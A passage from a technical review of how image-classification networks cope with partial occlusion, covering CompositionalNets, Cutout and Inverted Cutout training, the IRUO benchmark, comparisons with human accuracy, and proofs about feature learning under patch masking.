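| Flat masks | 40.9% | 46.8% |
| Pasted objects | 48.6% | 46.0% |
| Vehicles with nothing in front | 85.4% | 77.7% |

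Zhu and colleagues suggest that a flat mask mainly suppresses some of the network's features, while a real object also activates misleading ones. A cat in front of a bus, for example, would activate features that respond to fur. The memory would then start from a wrong pattern instead of an incomplete one, and might well settle on the wrong answer.

This explanation is sensible, but the last row of the table weakens it. The memory also lowered the score on unoccluded vehicles by 7.7 points, so it suited these pictures badly even without an occluder. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the pictures were more complex than those used in earlier work on the method, and that a Hopfield network can store only a limited number of patterns. The occluders alone cannot explain why the memory gave no gain on vehicles behind pasted objects, unless something else explains the loss on unoccluded ones.

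People scored 93.3% on the vehicles behind pasted objects, while the best standard network, VGG16, scored 62.6%. People had unlimited time and a red box around the target, and they typed the name of the object without knowing the five possible categories. The 93.3% leaves out 5,359 of about 24,700 answers because they matched none of the categories or more than one. Counting all of these as errors would lower human accuracy to about 73%. That would be too harsh, since the networks only had to choose among five options, but people would still be ahead of every model in the study. The visible fragments therefore contained enough information for higher accuracy, and the networks failed to use it.

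Zhu and colleagues also built a model that uses the arrangement of parts. It first detects labelled parts such as wheels and licence plates, then gives more weight to those that appear where the class would normally have them. It correctly classified 67.0% of vehicles behind pasted objects. When they replaced the second stage with one that registered which parts were present but ignored their positions, accuracy on these vehicles fell by 8.1 points to 58.9%, compared with a fall of 3 points on clear vehicles.

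So knowing how the parts are arranged helped most when the occluders could mislead, as object-structure learning predicts. But this model learned its parts from human annotations of 113 part types. Its success shows that such knowledge is useful, but doesn't show that an ordinary classifier acquires it by training on occluded pictures.

### Do people learn to separate objects from one another?

The preprint concludes from its results on networks that people become robust by learning to separate natural objects from one another, not simply by learning to recognise partial views. Its argument is that geometric shapes and natural objects both give a network partial views to learn from, so training on either should have worked if partial views were enough. But only natural occluders produced networks that coped with natural occlusion in a human-like way.

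This fits the broader idea in Jang's *Ecological Vision Hypothesis* that people's vision is robust because they often meet difficult viewing conditions, and that networks trained on similar conditions should become more robust and more human-like. The self-supervised networks in Coggan and Tong's conference abstract also fit this idea. They learned without class labels through contrastive learning, in which a network learns to tell whether two altered views come from the same picture. They were at least as human-like as the networks trained with labels, so the benefit of natural occluders does not depend on labels.

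The stronger claim about separating objects is open to doubt, because the two kinds of occluder may not give equivalent partial views. Polka dots or bars leave many small fragments of the target visible, while a chair tends to leave one or two large pieces. A network trained on natural objects may do better with large pieces because it has had more practice with them, without having learned to separate objects. The occluders may also differ in severity. Parde and colleagues found an advantage for severe noise over mild weather, which shows that naturalistic training images are not always better.

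Coggan and Tong's flat outlines complicate the argument further, because networks trained on them became more human-like even though a silhouette contains none of an object's inner detail. Some of the benefit must therefore come from the shape of the boundary or of the pieces left visible. Natural textures added more, but they also introduced a much wider range of colours and patterns than flat fills did. A useful control would keep the outline of each pasted object and fill it with a scrambled version of its texture. If objects with intact textures still gave better results, the case that networks learn to separate objects would be considerably stronger.

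Ding and colleagues provide some evidence from robotics on occluder shape and texture. They covered parts of the camera images while training a robot controller that also learns to predict future video. In testing, the robot had a clear view but faced table and wall textures absent from training. Across 50 simulated tasks, the success rate was 7.6% without occluders in training, 27.4% with Random Erasing and 50.6% with occluders of varied shapes, including natural objects filled with a flat colour. Restoring the objects' natural textures gave 53.4%. In a second set of tasks, the flat-coloured version did slightly better than the textured one, with 70.6% against 68.3%.

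The shapes came from a collection of occluders that Ding and colleagues credit to Coggan and Tong, but half of them were synthetic patterns, so the result does not show that natural outlines caused the large gain. Each figure also comes from a single trained controller. Still, varied shapes helped with a visual change other than occlusion, which memorising the occluders would not easily explain. Realistic texture made little difference, though it may matter more when the test itself contains textured occluders.

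A network's resemblance to people is also limited evidence about how people learn. Tousi (2025) suggests that vision-language models, which learn from pictures together with text, infer hidden parts in a more human-like way because they can draw on linguistic context. If so, networks can come to resemble people by more than one route, and a match in performance does not show which one people took. People also see objects move behind one another and view them with two eyes, which gives them information that a still photograph with something pasted onto it lacks.

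A more direct test of whether a network separates occluder from object would make the boundary between them hard to see. *A deeper look into occlusion types and their impact on object recognition* describes suitable pictures, in which horizontal lines cover about a quarter of an object and blend in with either the object or the background. If a network had learned to separate objects by finding their boundaries, its advantage should shrink on these pictures. Pasted objects, by contrast, usually have sharp edges and lighting that doesn't match the scene. A network could learn to recognise those signs of pasting and do well on every new pasted object, but gain much less when a real chair stands in front of a real person.

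## Do the gains hold on real photographs, and do part-based models do better?

Training with artificial occluders helps networks recognise vehicles behind real occluders, but the size of the gain varies a lot between studies. Part-based models did much better than ordinary networks on the same vehicles only when the ordinary networks had no occlusion training. On a more varied collection of real photographs, the best-known part-based model performed worst of the models tested.

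### How a CompositionalNet works

The 2019 compositional model described earlier worked beside an ordinary network and took over only when that network's score was low. On its own, it classified 92.1% of unoccluded vehicles correctly, compared with 99.2% for VGG-16. *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) combines the two into a single network, called a CompositionalNet, which matches VGG-16 on unoccluded vehicles.

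A CompositionalNet keeps the earlier model's dictionary of recurring parts, which requires no part labels. VGG-16 turns the picture into a coarse grid with a feature vector at each position, and each part is a cluster of similar vectors, such as those for the tops of bicycle wheels or the sides of school buses.

Write f(p) for the feature vector at position p, s(f(p), k) for how well it matches cluster k, and α for the weight that a class gives to that cluster at that position:

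fit(class, p) = Σ over k of α(class, p, k) · s(f(p), k)

For cars, the weights for wheel clusters are high near the bottom of the picture. Each class has four maps of these weights, which come to represent different viewpoints during training.

The occluder model uses the same clusters but has no map. Its weights, β, are the same at every position and for every class:

fit(occluder, p) = Σ over k of β(k) · s(f(p), k)

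There are five sets of these weights, some suited to plain surfaces and others to textured ones, and the best-fitting set counts. At each position the network keeps whichever fit is higher, the class's or the occluder's, and adds up the results:

score(class) = Σ over p of max[log fit(class, p), log fit(occluder, p)]

The class with the highest score from any of its four viewpoints wins.

Suppose a pedestrian hides the front wheel of a car, and the logarithm of the fit there is −12 for the car model and −5 for the occluder model (both figures are invented). Without the occluder model, this position would lower the car class's score by 12, perhaps enough for another class to win. With it, the score falls by 5, as does the score of every other class that fits the pedestrian badly. The occluder model therefore limits how much a covered position can lower the right class's score. It does not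 protect against an occluder that looks like a part of another class and appears where that class would have the part, because that class still fits well there.

A CompositionalNet needs no occluded training pictures, but it uses some prior knowledge of occluders. Kortylewski and colleagues learn the occluder weights from photographs that contain none of the target classes but show the sort of thing that might stand in front of a vehicle.

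### The test on real vehicles

To test networks on real occlusion, Kortylewski and colleagues cropped vehicles out of COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs in which people have outlined the objects. They estimated the severity of each vehicle's occlusion from how much of the vehicle was visible. The training set had 2,036 unoccluded vehicles. One condition added Cutout squares 70 pixels wide to these pictures, and another added four types of occluder: white boxes, noise boxes, textured boxes and objects cut from photographs. The table shows percentage accuracy on the real photographs. The CompositionalNet is the multi-layer version, which combines the results from two depths of VGG-16.

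| Network and training pictures | 0% covered | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, unoccluded | 99.1 | 88.7 | 78.8 | 63.0 | 82.4 |
| VGG-16, Cutout | 99.3 | 90.9 | 87.5 | 75.3 | 88.3 |
| VGG-16, four pasted types | 99.3 | 92.3 | 89.9 | 80.8 | 90.6 |
| CompositionalNet, unoccluded | 99.4 | 95.3 | 90.9 | 86.3 | 93.0 |
| CompositionalNet, four pasted types | 99.4 | 95.8 | 91.8 | 90.4 | 94.4 |

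Both kinds of occlusion training helped VGG-16 with real occluders, and the gain grew with the severity of the occlusion. The CompositionalNet still did better than VGG-16, even though it had not seen an occluded vehicle in training. Cutout did not improve the CompositionalNet, whose average went from 93.0% to 92.9%.

The hardest level has only 73 pictures, so an accuracy of 80.8% means 59 correct answers, with a standard error of about 4.6 points. In the order of the table, the five networks classified 46, 55, 59, 63 and 66 pictures correctly, so the CompositionalNet without occlusion training beat the best VGG-16 by four pictures. The 40–60% level has 306 pictures and is better evidence for Cutout. The gain there was 8.7 points, almost three standard errors even without accounting for both networks being tested on the same pictures.

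The averages also give those 73 pictures as much weight as the 2,036 unoccluded ones. If every picture counted equally, VGG-16 would rise from 93.8% to 95.6% with Cutout and 96.3% with pasted occluders, and the CompositionalNet trained on unoccluded pictures would score 97.3%. The order is the same, but the differences are much smaller. The published average is useful to readers who care about heavy occlusion however rare it is, while those who expect vehicles to be hidden about as often as in this test set should use the per-picture average.

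### A second team's results on the same photographs

Sampling error is only part of the uncertainty, because results also differ between training runs and network designs. Körschens, Bodesheim and Denzler used the same COCO test in *Occlusion-Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks via Inverted Cutout* and reported standard deviations. They tried eight versions of VGG-16, varying the last layers, the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) and whether they fine-tuned the whole network or only its end.

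Cutout raised the average in seven of the eight versions, but by about one point or less in five of them. The largest gain was 4.8 points, and one version lost 3.4. At the hardest level, three of the eight got worse. The mean change was only about 1 point, compared with the 5.9 that Kortylewski and colleagues found. The two teams used different square sizes (16 to 128 pixels at random, against a fixed 70), which may explain some of the difference. But the eight versions differed by as much as 4 points before any occlusion training, so comparing one network with Cutout to one without is not very reliable.

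Inverted Cutout, a harsher form of occlusion training that hides all but a small patch of the picture, gave much more consistent results. It improved all eight versions, by 5.7 to 11.2 points. The best version averaged 94.6% (standard deviation 0.4), above the 93.0% of the CompositionalNet trained on unoccluded pictures and about level with the 94.4% of the one trained with pasted occluders. At the hardest level, the best Inverted Cutout version reached 92.8%.

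Körschens and colleagues suggest that Cutout works less well because it leaves most of the object in view, so the network can keep relying on parts that usually appear together and fails when several of them are missing at once. With Inverted Cutout, the network has to recognise the object from whichever patch is left. The severity of the occlusion also matters. In their tests on artificial occluders, one version trained only with 16-pixel patches classified 56.4% of unoccluded vehicles correctly, and mixing patch sizes worked better than any fixed size.

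The best version averages its features over all positions before choosing a class, so its last stage cannot use the arrangement of parts. The features cover fairly large areas and may capture some local arrangement. But this network discards the overall layout and still did at least as well on these photographs as one built around it, which suggests that a classifier can handle real occlusion of vehicles mostly by drawing evidence from many parts.

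### Do stronger networks close the gap?

The longer follow-up paper, also titled *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, repeats the COCO test with ResNet50 and ResNeXt, a later, related network. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the VGG-16 figures from above for comparison.

| Underlying network | Ordinary, unoccluded training | Ordinary, pasted occluders | CompositionalNet, unoccluded training | CompositionalNet, pasted occluders |
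|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 82.4 | 90.6 | 93.0 | 94.4 |
| ResNet50 | 86.6 | 92.8 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| ResNeXt | 88.5 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 95.0 |

When trained on images with pasted occluders, an ordinary ResNeXt reached 94.1% accuracy and its compositional counterpart reached 95.0%. At the hardest occlusion level, the ordinary model got 65 of the 73 pictures right and the compositional one got 67, which is not a significant difference. Occlusion training added 5.6 points to the ordinary ResNeXt's accuracy but only 0.2 to the compositional one's.

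On these vehicles, occlusion training and the part-based design are largely substitutes for each other. The ordinary network may have learned from occluded pictures something like what the CompositionalNet has built in. However, networks can reach similar accuracy by different methods, and Inverted Cutout reached about the same level with a final stage that ignores position. Some of the 73 pictures may also show too little of the vehicle for any network to classify, which would limit the accuracy of all of them.

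The part-based design did need less data. A compositional ResNeXt trained on unoccluded vehicles from a different collection, PASCAL3D+, averaged 93.5% on the COCO photographs, close to the score of the ordinary ResNeXt with occlusion training. The ordinary model's training set came from COCO and was five times as large once Kortylewski and colleagues added the occluded copies.

### Does Cutout's gain on real occluders rule out memorisation?

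The real occluders in the COCO photographs are people, poles and other large objects, which don't look much like flat squares. A network that had learned only to detect and ignore flat squares would gain nothing on these photographs. VGG-16 did gain, clearly so at the 40–60% level, which counts against the strictest form of occluder memorisation. The gains with Inverted Cutout are stronger evidence, because they are larger and more consistent, and because a picture hidden except for one patch resembles a street scene even less.

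The gain may not come from learning about object structure, though. VGG-16 has well over a hundred million parameters, and Kortylewski and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 2,000 images. Almost anything that reduced overfitting might have made it more accurate on difficult images of every kind. Such a general improvement would normally also raise accuracy on unoccluded images, but that was already 99.1%, so it had little room to rise.

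The follow-up paper also reports experiments on object detection, in which the network has to find the vehicle and draw a box around it as well as name it. The team trained Faster R-CNN, a standard detector, on PASCAL3D+ vehicles and tested it on the COCO photographs. The scores are average precision, in per cent, which counts a detection as correct only if the class is right and the predicted box overlaps the true one well enough.

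| Detector and training | 0% covered | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, unoccluded | 77.2 | 59.0 | 40.8 | 24.6 |
| Faster R-CNN, Cutout | 80.7 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 33.3 |
| Faster R-CNN, pasted objects | 82.5 | 66.0 | 50.7 | 45.6 |
| CompositionalNet, unoccluded | 86.8 | 77.8 | 65.4 | 59.6 |

Cutout raised the score by 3.5 points on unoccluded vehicles and by about 4 at the two middle levels of occlusion, so most of its benefit at those levels could come from general regularisation. The gain was clearly larger only at the hardest level, at 8.7 points, and that result is the least certain. Training with pasted objects raised the score by 5.3 points on unoccluded vehicles and by 21.0 on the most heavily occluded ones, a difference that general regularisation does not easily explain. A direct control would be to train another copy of the model with an augmentation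 that covers nothing, tuned to match Cutout's clean accuracy, and compare the two on photographs with real occluders.

Another reason for the CompositionalNet's lead in detection is that its detector separates each vehicle from its surroundings and gives the surroundings less weight. Aeroplanes often appear against blue sky, for example, and a detector that relies on the sky will report aeroplanes that are not there once it has to accept weak evidence. When the team weighted object and surroundings equally, the average score fell from 72.4% to 61.1%, about the same as Faster R-CNN trained with pasted objects (61.2%). So the lead in this test depended on how the model handled context, not just on its part-based design.

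### Beyond vehicles

Vehicles suit a CompositionalNet because they are rigid and a few viewpoints cover most photographs of them. To test other objects, the follow-up paper introduces Occluded-ImageNet, which uses 25, 50 or 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes and pastes COCO objects over the test pictures. The paper compares an ordinary ResNeXt trained with Cutout and a compositional ResNeXt trained on unoccluded pictures. The figures are percentages for 100 classes.

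| Network | 0% covered | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt, Cutout | 97.1 | 53.0 | 25.5 | 10.5 |
| Compositional ResNeXt | 94.2 | 56.1 | 32.6 | 16.0 |

The CompositionalNet did better than the Cutout-trained network at every level of occlusion and worse without any, but both did badly. The Cutout-trained network lost 44 points when 20–40% of the object was covered, whereas VGG-16 with Cutout lost about 8 at that level on the COCO vehicles. Robustness to occlusion on a small set of vehicle classes is therefore weak evidence of robustness on a hundred varied ones. The experiment did not include a ResNeXt trained without Cutout, so we can't tell how much Cutout helped.

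Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test with real occlusion in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition* (journal version March 2026). Their benchmark, IRUO (Image Recognition Under Occlusion), consists of about 88,000 crops from video frames in 23 classes, many of them animals. Each object is labelled as unoccluded, up to 50% hidden, or more than 50% hidden. The 26,400 test pictures are frames showing roughly a thousand different objects, so they are less varied than 26,400 unrelated photographs would be.

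The team fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet, using only unoccluded pictures from IRUO. "Feature differences" in the table is the method of Cen and colleagues, which adds an occluder's effect inside the network. The last column is the share of clean accuracy that remains under heavy occlusion, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Network | Unoccluded | More than 50% hidden | Share retained |
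|---|---|---|---|
| CompositionalNet | 66.7% | 32.1% | 48% |
| VGG-16 | 75.5% | 43.0% | 57% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 81.1% | 49.6% | 61% |
| ResNeXt-50, Mixup | 79.3% | 49.0% | 62% |
| ResNeXt-50, CutMix | 78.5% | 48.0% | 61% |
| ResNeXt-50, feature differences | 78.1% | 47.9% | 61% |
| Swin | 89.1% | 59.4% | 67% |
| Swin, Mixup | 89.4% | 59.7% | 67% |
| Swin, CutMix | 88.5% | 58.1% | 66% |

Kassaw and colleagues conclude that every network degrades at about the same rate, so none has an advantage specific to occlusion. This is roughly true in percentage points, with losses in the table ranging from about 30 to 35. It is less true as a proportion of clean accuracy, of which Swin kept two thirds and the CompositionalNet less than half. By that measure, more accurate networks also tended to be more robust.

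The CompositionalNet's failure is hard to reconcile with its success on COCO. Kassaw and colleagues attribute it to the greater variety of scenes and classes in IRUO. The number of classes alone cannot be the reason, because a CompositionalNet scored 94.2% on a hundred unoccluded ImageNet classes, though with the stronger ResNeXt as its backbone. Animals are a more likely cause, because a map of expected positions suits a bus much better than a cat, which can curl up or stretch out. The follow-up paper had also said that the model needed to represent animals better. The low score on unoccluded pictures fits this explanation. If the maps fit poorly, the occluder model will also tend to treat visible parts of the animal as occluded, and the network will discard good evidence.

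### Why did CutMix and feature differences not help?

CutMix produced large gains in the tests with blank and patterned blocks described earlier. But on IRUO's heavily occluded photographs, it slightly lowered accuracy for all three networks that Kassaw and colleagues tried it on, by 1.6 points for ResNeXt, 1.3 for Swin and 0.7 for DeiT, another vision transformer. Mixup changed accuracy by between −0.6 and +0.3 points.

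The team also tested the same CutMix-trained ResNeXt on unoccluded pictures to which they had added artificial occluders. When boxes with a zebra-stripe texture hid more than half of the object, CutMix raised the model's accuracy from 26.7% to 48.4%. Accuracy rose 3.5 points with pasted objects and fell 2 points with white boxes. The large gain on striped boxes, alongside a small loss on real occluders, is what we would expect from occluder memorisation if patterned boxes resemble CutMix's pasted rectangles. The two transformers showed no such gain on the textured boxes, so the effect is not a general property of CutMix.

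Cen and colleagues used feature differences to gain 11 points on ImageNet when the same occluders appeared in training and testing. Kassaw and colleagues could not obtain the original occluders, so they trained with other objects from COCO, such as stop signs and refrigerators, which differed from those in the tests. ResNeXt then lost 1.7 points under heavy real occlusion and 2.8 behind pasted objects. Kassaw and colleagues suggest that the earlier gain may have depended on the match between training and test occluders. Their version of the method may also have trained less well, since accuracy on unoccluded pictures fell by 3 points. The share of clean accuracy that the network retained under occlusion did not change.

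Not every later method has failed this way. *D-Feat Occlusions* (Mallick, 2025) fills in the occluded pixels with generated content during fine-tuning, or adds features from a diffusion model (a network trained to generate pictures) to those of the classifier. The diffusion-feature approach improved robustness on ImageNet with simulated occlusion and on a new collection of real occlusions. The method of Gijzen and colleagues, which also locates the occluder before classifying, has been tested only on artificial occluders.

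### Can artificial occluders stand in for real ones?

Kassaw and colleagues argue that artificial occlusion can stand in for real occlusion if the aim is to find out which network is better. They ranked 14 combinations of network and training method on real occlusion and on five artificial kinds: white, black, noise and textured boxes, and pasted objects. The rankings agreed more than random ones would (Friedman test, p < 10⁻⁸ at both levels of severity).

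That result rules out only random rankings, and networks as unequal as Swin and VGG-16 will come out in the same order on almost any test. Five of the six rankings also came from artificial occlusion, so agreement among those five could have produced a small p-value even if real occlusion had ranked the networks differently. The correlation between the published ranks for real occlusion and those for each artificial kind is a more direct measure. Under heavy occlusion, it is about 0.95 for black boxes, 0.81 for pasted objects and 0.63 for textured boxes. Black boxes were the best substitute here, even though pasted objects look more natural.

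There were large exceptions. The original Vision Transformer, ViT, came eighth of 14 under light real occlusion and last on all five artificial kinds. Its accuracy was 65.9% on the real photographs and 41.1% on images with white boxes. Artificial boxes also made light occlusion look too easy for the other networks. Swin's accuracy fell by less than a point when black boxes hid up to half of the object, but by 14 points when real things hid as much. Some of that difference may not come from the occluder, since frames in which animals overlap are probably more crowded and confusing.

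The vehicle experiments contain similar exceptions. TDAPNet, a network that uses attention to suppress features from occluded regions, beat VGG-16 by 17.6 points when pasted objects hid 60–80% of a vehicle. On COCO photographs with the same level of occlusion, its lead was only 6.9 points, or five pictures. A CompositionalNet built on an earlier layer of ResNeXt scored 3.4 points lower than one built on VGG-16 on artificial occluders, but matched it on real ones. The follow-up paper conjectures that training on ImageNet made ResNeXt's features insensitive to natural occlusion but not to artificial occluders.

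The preprint *Exposure to naturalistic occlusion promotes generalized, human-like robustness in deep neural networks*, described earlier, reaches the opposite conclusion about common artificial occluders. The two conclusions are compatible because the studies compare different things. The preprint compares networks trained on different occluders, so a test with geometric shapes favours those trained on geometric shapes. Most of the networks in IRUO had no such training, so no artificial test favoured them in this way. The CutMix result shows what happens when one of those networks has had some. **Artificial occluders are reasonable for comparing very different networks but poor for measuring what occlusion training has added.** However, the preprint's natural occluders are objects cut out of photographs, so its evidence does not extend to real occlusion either.

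### How close are the best networks to people?

Twenty people each classified 200 pictures from a sample of 552 IRUO pictures. They answered a series of simple questions, such as whether the picture showed an animal, so they didn't have to remember all 23 classes. After Kassaw and colleagues removed the two weakest participants, the other 18 scored 94.7% on unoccluded objects, 86.2% under light occlusion and 80.0% under heavy occlusion. Swin with Mixup scored 94.0%, 83.7% and 77.2%. With only 184 pictures at each level, gaps of 2 to 3 points are within sampling error.

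This differs greatly from the result of Zhu and colleagues, who found people 30 points ahead of VGG-16 on vehicles behind pasted objects. Kassaw and colleagues criticise that study for using only 500 test pictures, unrealistic scenes and old networks. The newer networks probably account for much of the difference, since VGG-16 was still 25 points behind people under heavy occlusion in the IRUO sample.

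The gap between people and Swin reopened under what Kassaw and colleagues call diffuse occlusion, where the object is visible through many small openings, as through a fence or leaves. They simulated this with grey lines and grids. At the highest severity, 70–90%, people's lead over Swin was about 9 points larger than with solid grey boxes. In a second experiment, they covered the picture with a regular pattern of squares between 1 and 16 pixels wide. Squares 4 pixels wide or smaller lowered Swin's accuracy much more than people's, but with 16-pixel squares there was little difference between the two.

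Swin's design may explain this, since it first divides the picture into patches 4 pixels wide. A large occluder fills some patches and leaves others clean, so the network can ignore the affected ones, whereas a fine pattern contaminates every patch. Each experiment used only about 250 pictures and five people, so the exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain, but the explanation is plausible and also suggests why training with solid squares might not prepare a network for a fence. In *Visual Recognition Models for Scenes of Partial Object Occlusion*, Kassaw (2025) tried adding trained inputs ahead of the image patches to filter out diffuse occlusion. This improved the accuracy of vision transformers on diffusely occluded pictures with little extra computation.

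### Why did IRUO train only on unoccluded pictures?

The IRUO results would be more informative about occlusion training if the benchmark had included its usual forms, Cutout and pasted objects. Kassaw and colleagues write that they left these out because earlier work suggested that training on occluded pictures does not benefit models, but neither of the two papers they cite supports this.

In the 2020 CompositionalNet paper, VGG-16 gained, on average, 5.9 points on real photographs from Cutout and 8.2 from pasted occluders. Kortylewski and colleagues acknowledged that augmentation improved the network but objected that the improvement did not go far enough. The closest their paper comes to showing no benefit is that Cutout did not improve the multi-layer CompositionalNet, which was already robust. Zhu and colleagues proposed training on unoccluded pictures because no training set could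 cover all the ways one object can hide another. That is an argument about what a fair test should look like, and they did not train any network on occluded pictures to see whether it would help.

So IRUO is good evidence that CutMix and feature differences add little under real occlusion, and that a CompositionalNet can fail on varied objects. It doesn't count against Cutout, Inverted Cutout or pasted objects, because no published work has tested them on it. The benchmark's training pictures include some with real occlusion, so the experiment would be fairly easy to run. One copy of a network would train on unoccluded pictures, a second on pictures with black squares, a third on pictures with pasted objects and a fourth on pictures with real occlusion, all with the same number of pictures. Testing all four on the real photographs would give a transfer ratio for real occlusion, with the fourth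 copy's gain as the matched gain.

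## What changes inside a network trained on occluded images?

Occlusion training seems to change a network's responses to occluded images far more than its responses to clean ones. Proofs about simplified networks show how hiding patches could lead a network to learn rarer features, but experiments with a pretrained network suggest that much of the gain comes from better use of features it already had.

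### Why hiding patches could teach rarer features

Training changes a network most on the pictures it gets wrong or classifies with little confidence. With two classes, a standard measure of error is log(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the total evidence for the correct label. The strength of the push towards the right answer is then

push = 1 / (1 + e^z)

Suppose a dog's face adds 4 to z and its tail adds nothing yet (both figures are invented). With the face visible, the push is only 0.018, so training barely changes the network's response to the tail. When a square covers the face, z drops to 0 and the push rises to 0.5. If the face is covered in a quarter of presentations, the average push is nearly eight times as strong as without squares, so the network learns the tail much faster.

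The published proofs mostly study a slightly different problem, in which a useful feature is rare across the training set. Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar (2022), in *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation*, use the example of a cow detector. If 900 of 1,000 training cows face right, the network learns what right-facing cows look like. It may fit the other 100 pictures by memorising something irrelevant in each one, such as a patch of background. Once it classifies those pictures correctly, their gradients shrink, and the network never learns what a left-facing cow looks like.

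In their mathematical model, a picture is a set of patches. One patch contains one of the class's features, and another contains strong random noise. A two-layer network scores each patch separately and adds up the scores. It fails to learn a feature if far fewer than σ^q training pictures contain it. Here σ is the size of the noise, and q, which is at least 3, describes the shape of the network's response. If that threshold were 300, the network would learn the 900 right-facing cows and memorise the pictures of the 100 left-facing ones. Adding a mirrored copy of every picture gives 1,000 cows facing each way, so the network learns both.

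The proof applies to augmentation that makes every feature equally common. Mirroring does this for the direction a cow faces, but covering one feature with a black square doesn't turn it into another. Shen and colleagues mention Cutout only as a method their approach might help explain.

*Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning* (Oh and Yun, 2024) adapts the model to those two methods. Each image has one feature patch, one patch of strong noise and several patches of weak noise. Cutout sets randomly chosen patches to zero. Early in training, the network's response to a feature grows in proportion to the number of images that contain it. A noise patch occurs in only one image, and the response to it grows in proportion to the patch's squared length.

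The next table applies this to 1,000 dog pictures, of which 900 show a face and 100 show a tail. The noise strengths are invented.

| What the network could learn | Relative speed |
|---|---|
| Face | 900 |
| A strong noise patch | 300 |
| Tail | 100 |
| A weak noise patch | 20 |

Without Cutout, the network learns the face and then fits each tail picture by memorising its strong noise patch, which is three times as fast as learning the tail. New tail pictures contain different noise, so the network can only guess their class. If the other class has the same mix of common and rare features, accuracy on new pictures is about 95%.

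If Cutout removes two of a picture's eight patches, it hides the strong noise and leaves the tail visible in 21% of presentations. In those presentations, the network learns the tail fastest. Accuracy on new pictures approaches 100%.

A feature found in only 10 pictures would be slower to learn than even the weak noise, and Cutout cannot hide all the weak patches at once. Oh and Yun proved that a network trained with Cutout fails to learn such features, while one trained with CutMix learns them. CutMix's labels depend on how much of each picture is present, and the network's error is lowest when every patch of a training picture contributes equally, however rare its feature. This includes noise patches, so the network also memorises noise, which Oh and Yun warn could reduce accuracy on real pictures.

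### What the proofs leave out

In this model, Cutout helps by hiding distractions rather than a dominant feature. Each picture contains only one full-strength feature of its class, so covering it leaves almost nothing useful to learn from. Yet under the theorem, the network classifies every covered version of the training pictures correctly, including those with that feature hidden, which it can do only by memorising noise. The Cutout-trained network therefore both learns rarer features and memorises parts of its training pictures.

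*Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization* (2025) uses a model closer to the example of the face and the tail. It treats CutMix as removing some of an image's meaningful features while mixing in others, and it considers images with several features of their class separately from those with only one. When an image has only one such feature, CutMix can weaken the only evidence for its label.

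In Oh and Yun's model, a network trained with Cutout can neither memorise occluders nor learn how patches are arranged. A patch set to zero adds nothing to the network's score, so there is no occluder to detect. The score is a sum over separate patches, as in a BagNet, so rearranging them does not change it. The proofs show how hiding patches could lead a network to use more local features, but only in a model that excludes the other two explanations. Their measure of success is also limited to performance on unoccluded images.

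Oh and Yun looked for the same effect in a real network by training a ResNet-18 on 10% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures and testing it on the rest. They rated how typical each picture is using a published score, with lower values for pictures that networks find harder. The misclassified pictures scored 0.687 on average with ordinary training, 0.679 with Cutout and 0.670 with CutMix. They read this as evidence that Cutout and CutMix teach rarer features, such as those of frogs in unusual colours.

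This is weak support because the differences are small, and any improvement that corrects the easier mistakes leaves the harder ones behind. Comparing methods with the same overall accuracy would be more informative.

### New features, or better use of old ones?

The proofs concern networks that learn features from scratch. Many occlusion experiments instead start from a network pretrained on ImageNet, which may already respond to tails and wheels but give them little weight. In their vehicle experiments, Körschens and colleagues first trained only new final layers on top of a frozen VGG-16 and then fine-tuned the whole network, which helps to separate learning new features from reweighting existing ones.

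They compared a final layer that averages each feature over all positions with one that can weight each position differently. The table shows average accuracy on COCO photographs of vehicles with real occlusion. Inverted Cutout hides everything except one square.

| Final layers | No occlusion training | Inverted Cutout, VGG-16 frozen | Inverted Cutout, everything fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over positions | 83.4% | 90.6% | 94.6% |
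| Weight each position | 87.5% | 93.0% | 93.9% |

About two thirds to nine tenths of the gain came without changing VGG-16's features. Those features were already good enough to recognise many occluded vehicles, and the new layers had to learn how to use them. Fine-tuning helped the averaging version more, and Körschens and colleagues suggest that it let that version build spatial information into the features. The individual features may instead have become more informative, and accuracy alone is not enough to tell which happened.

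Inverted Cutout keeps only one square of a 224-pixel picture, between 16 and 128 pixels wide, and leaves it at its original position and size. At most a third of the picture stays visible, and the average is about 12%. Very small objects can fall entirely outside the square, a limitation Körschens and colleagues acknowledge.

They offer two reasons why ordinary Cutout helps less. First, as mentioned earlier, the network can keep relying on parts that usually appear together. Second, the network concentrates on interpreting the covered area instead of the visible parts, which is close to occluder memorisation. They didn't measure either effect inside the network, but their tests with artificial occluders give some indirect evidence.

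The next table shows the accuracy of the fully fine-tuned averaging version with 60–80% of the vehicle hidden. The Cutout squares varied over the same range of sizes as the visible squares in Inverted Cutout.

| Occluder in the test | No occlusion training | Cutout | Inverted Cutout |
|---|---|---|---|
| White boxes | 62.9% | 88.2% | 95.8% |
| Noise boxes | 64.6% | 79.5% | 87.4% |
| Textured boxes | 61.4% | 77.6% | 85.4% |
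| Pasted objects | 68.4% | 80.3% | 92.1% |

White boxes are probably the closest match to the areas blanked out in both kinds of training. Cutout added 25.3 points on white boxes but only 11.9 on pasted objects, less than half as much. Inverted Cutout added 32.9 points on white boxes and 23.7 on pasted objects, or 72% as much. The network therefore seems to have learned something less specific to blank rectangles when more of the picture was hidden during training.

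Three of the four versions that Körschens and colleagues fully fine-tuned show this pattern. The exact ratios are uncertain because the accuracies without occlusion training varied by 3 to 7 points between runs. White boxes have no misleading texture, so some of the difference would remain even without memorisation.

It is hard to attribute Inverted Cutout's success to the network learning how distant parts fit together, because no image in this training shows both ends of a bus. The network can still learn roughly where each part appears in the frame, and its ImageNet pretraining included whole objects. But the new training rewards recognising a vehicle from one small area, which is much closer to learning to draw on many local features than to learning how they are arranged.

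### Why do responses to clean pictures barely change?

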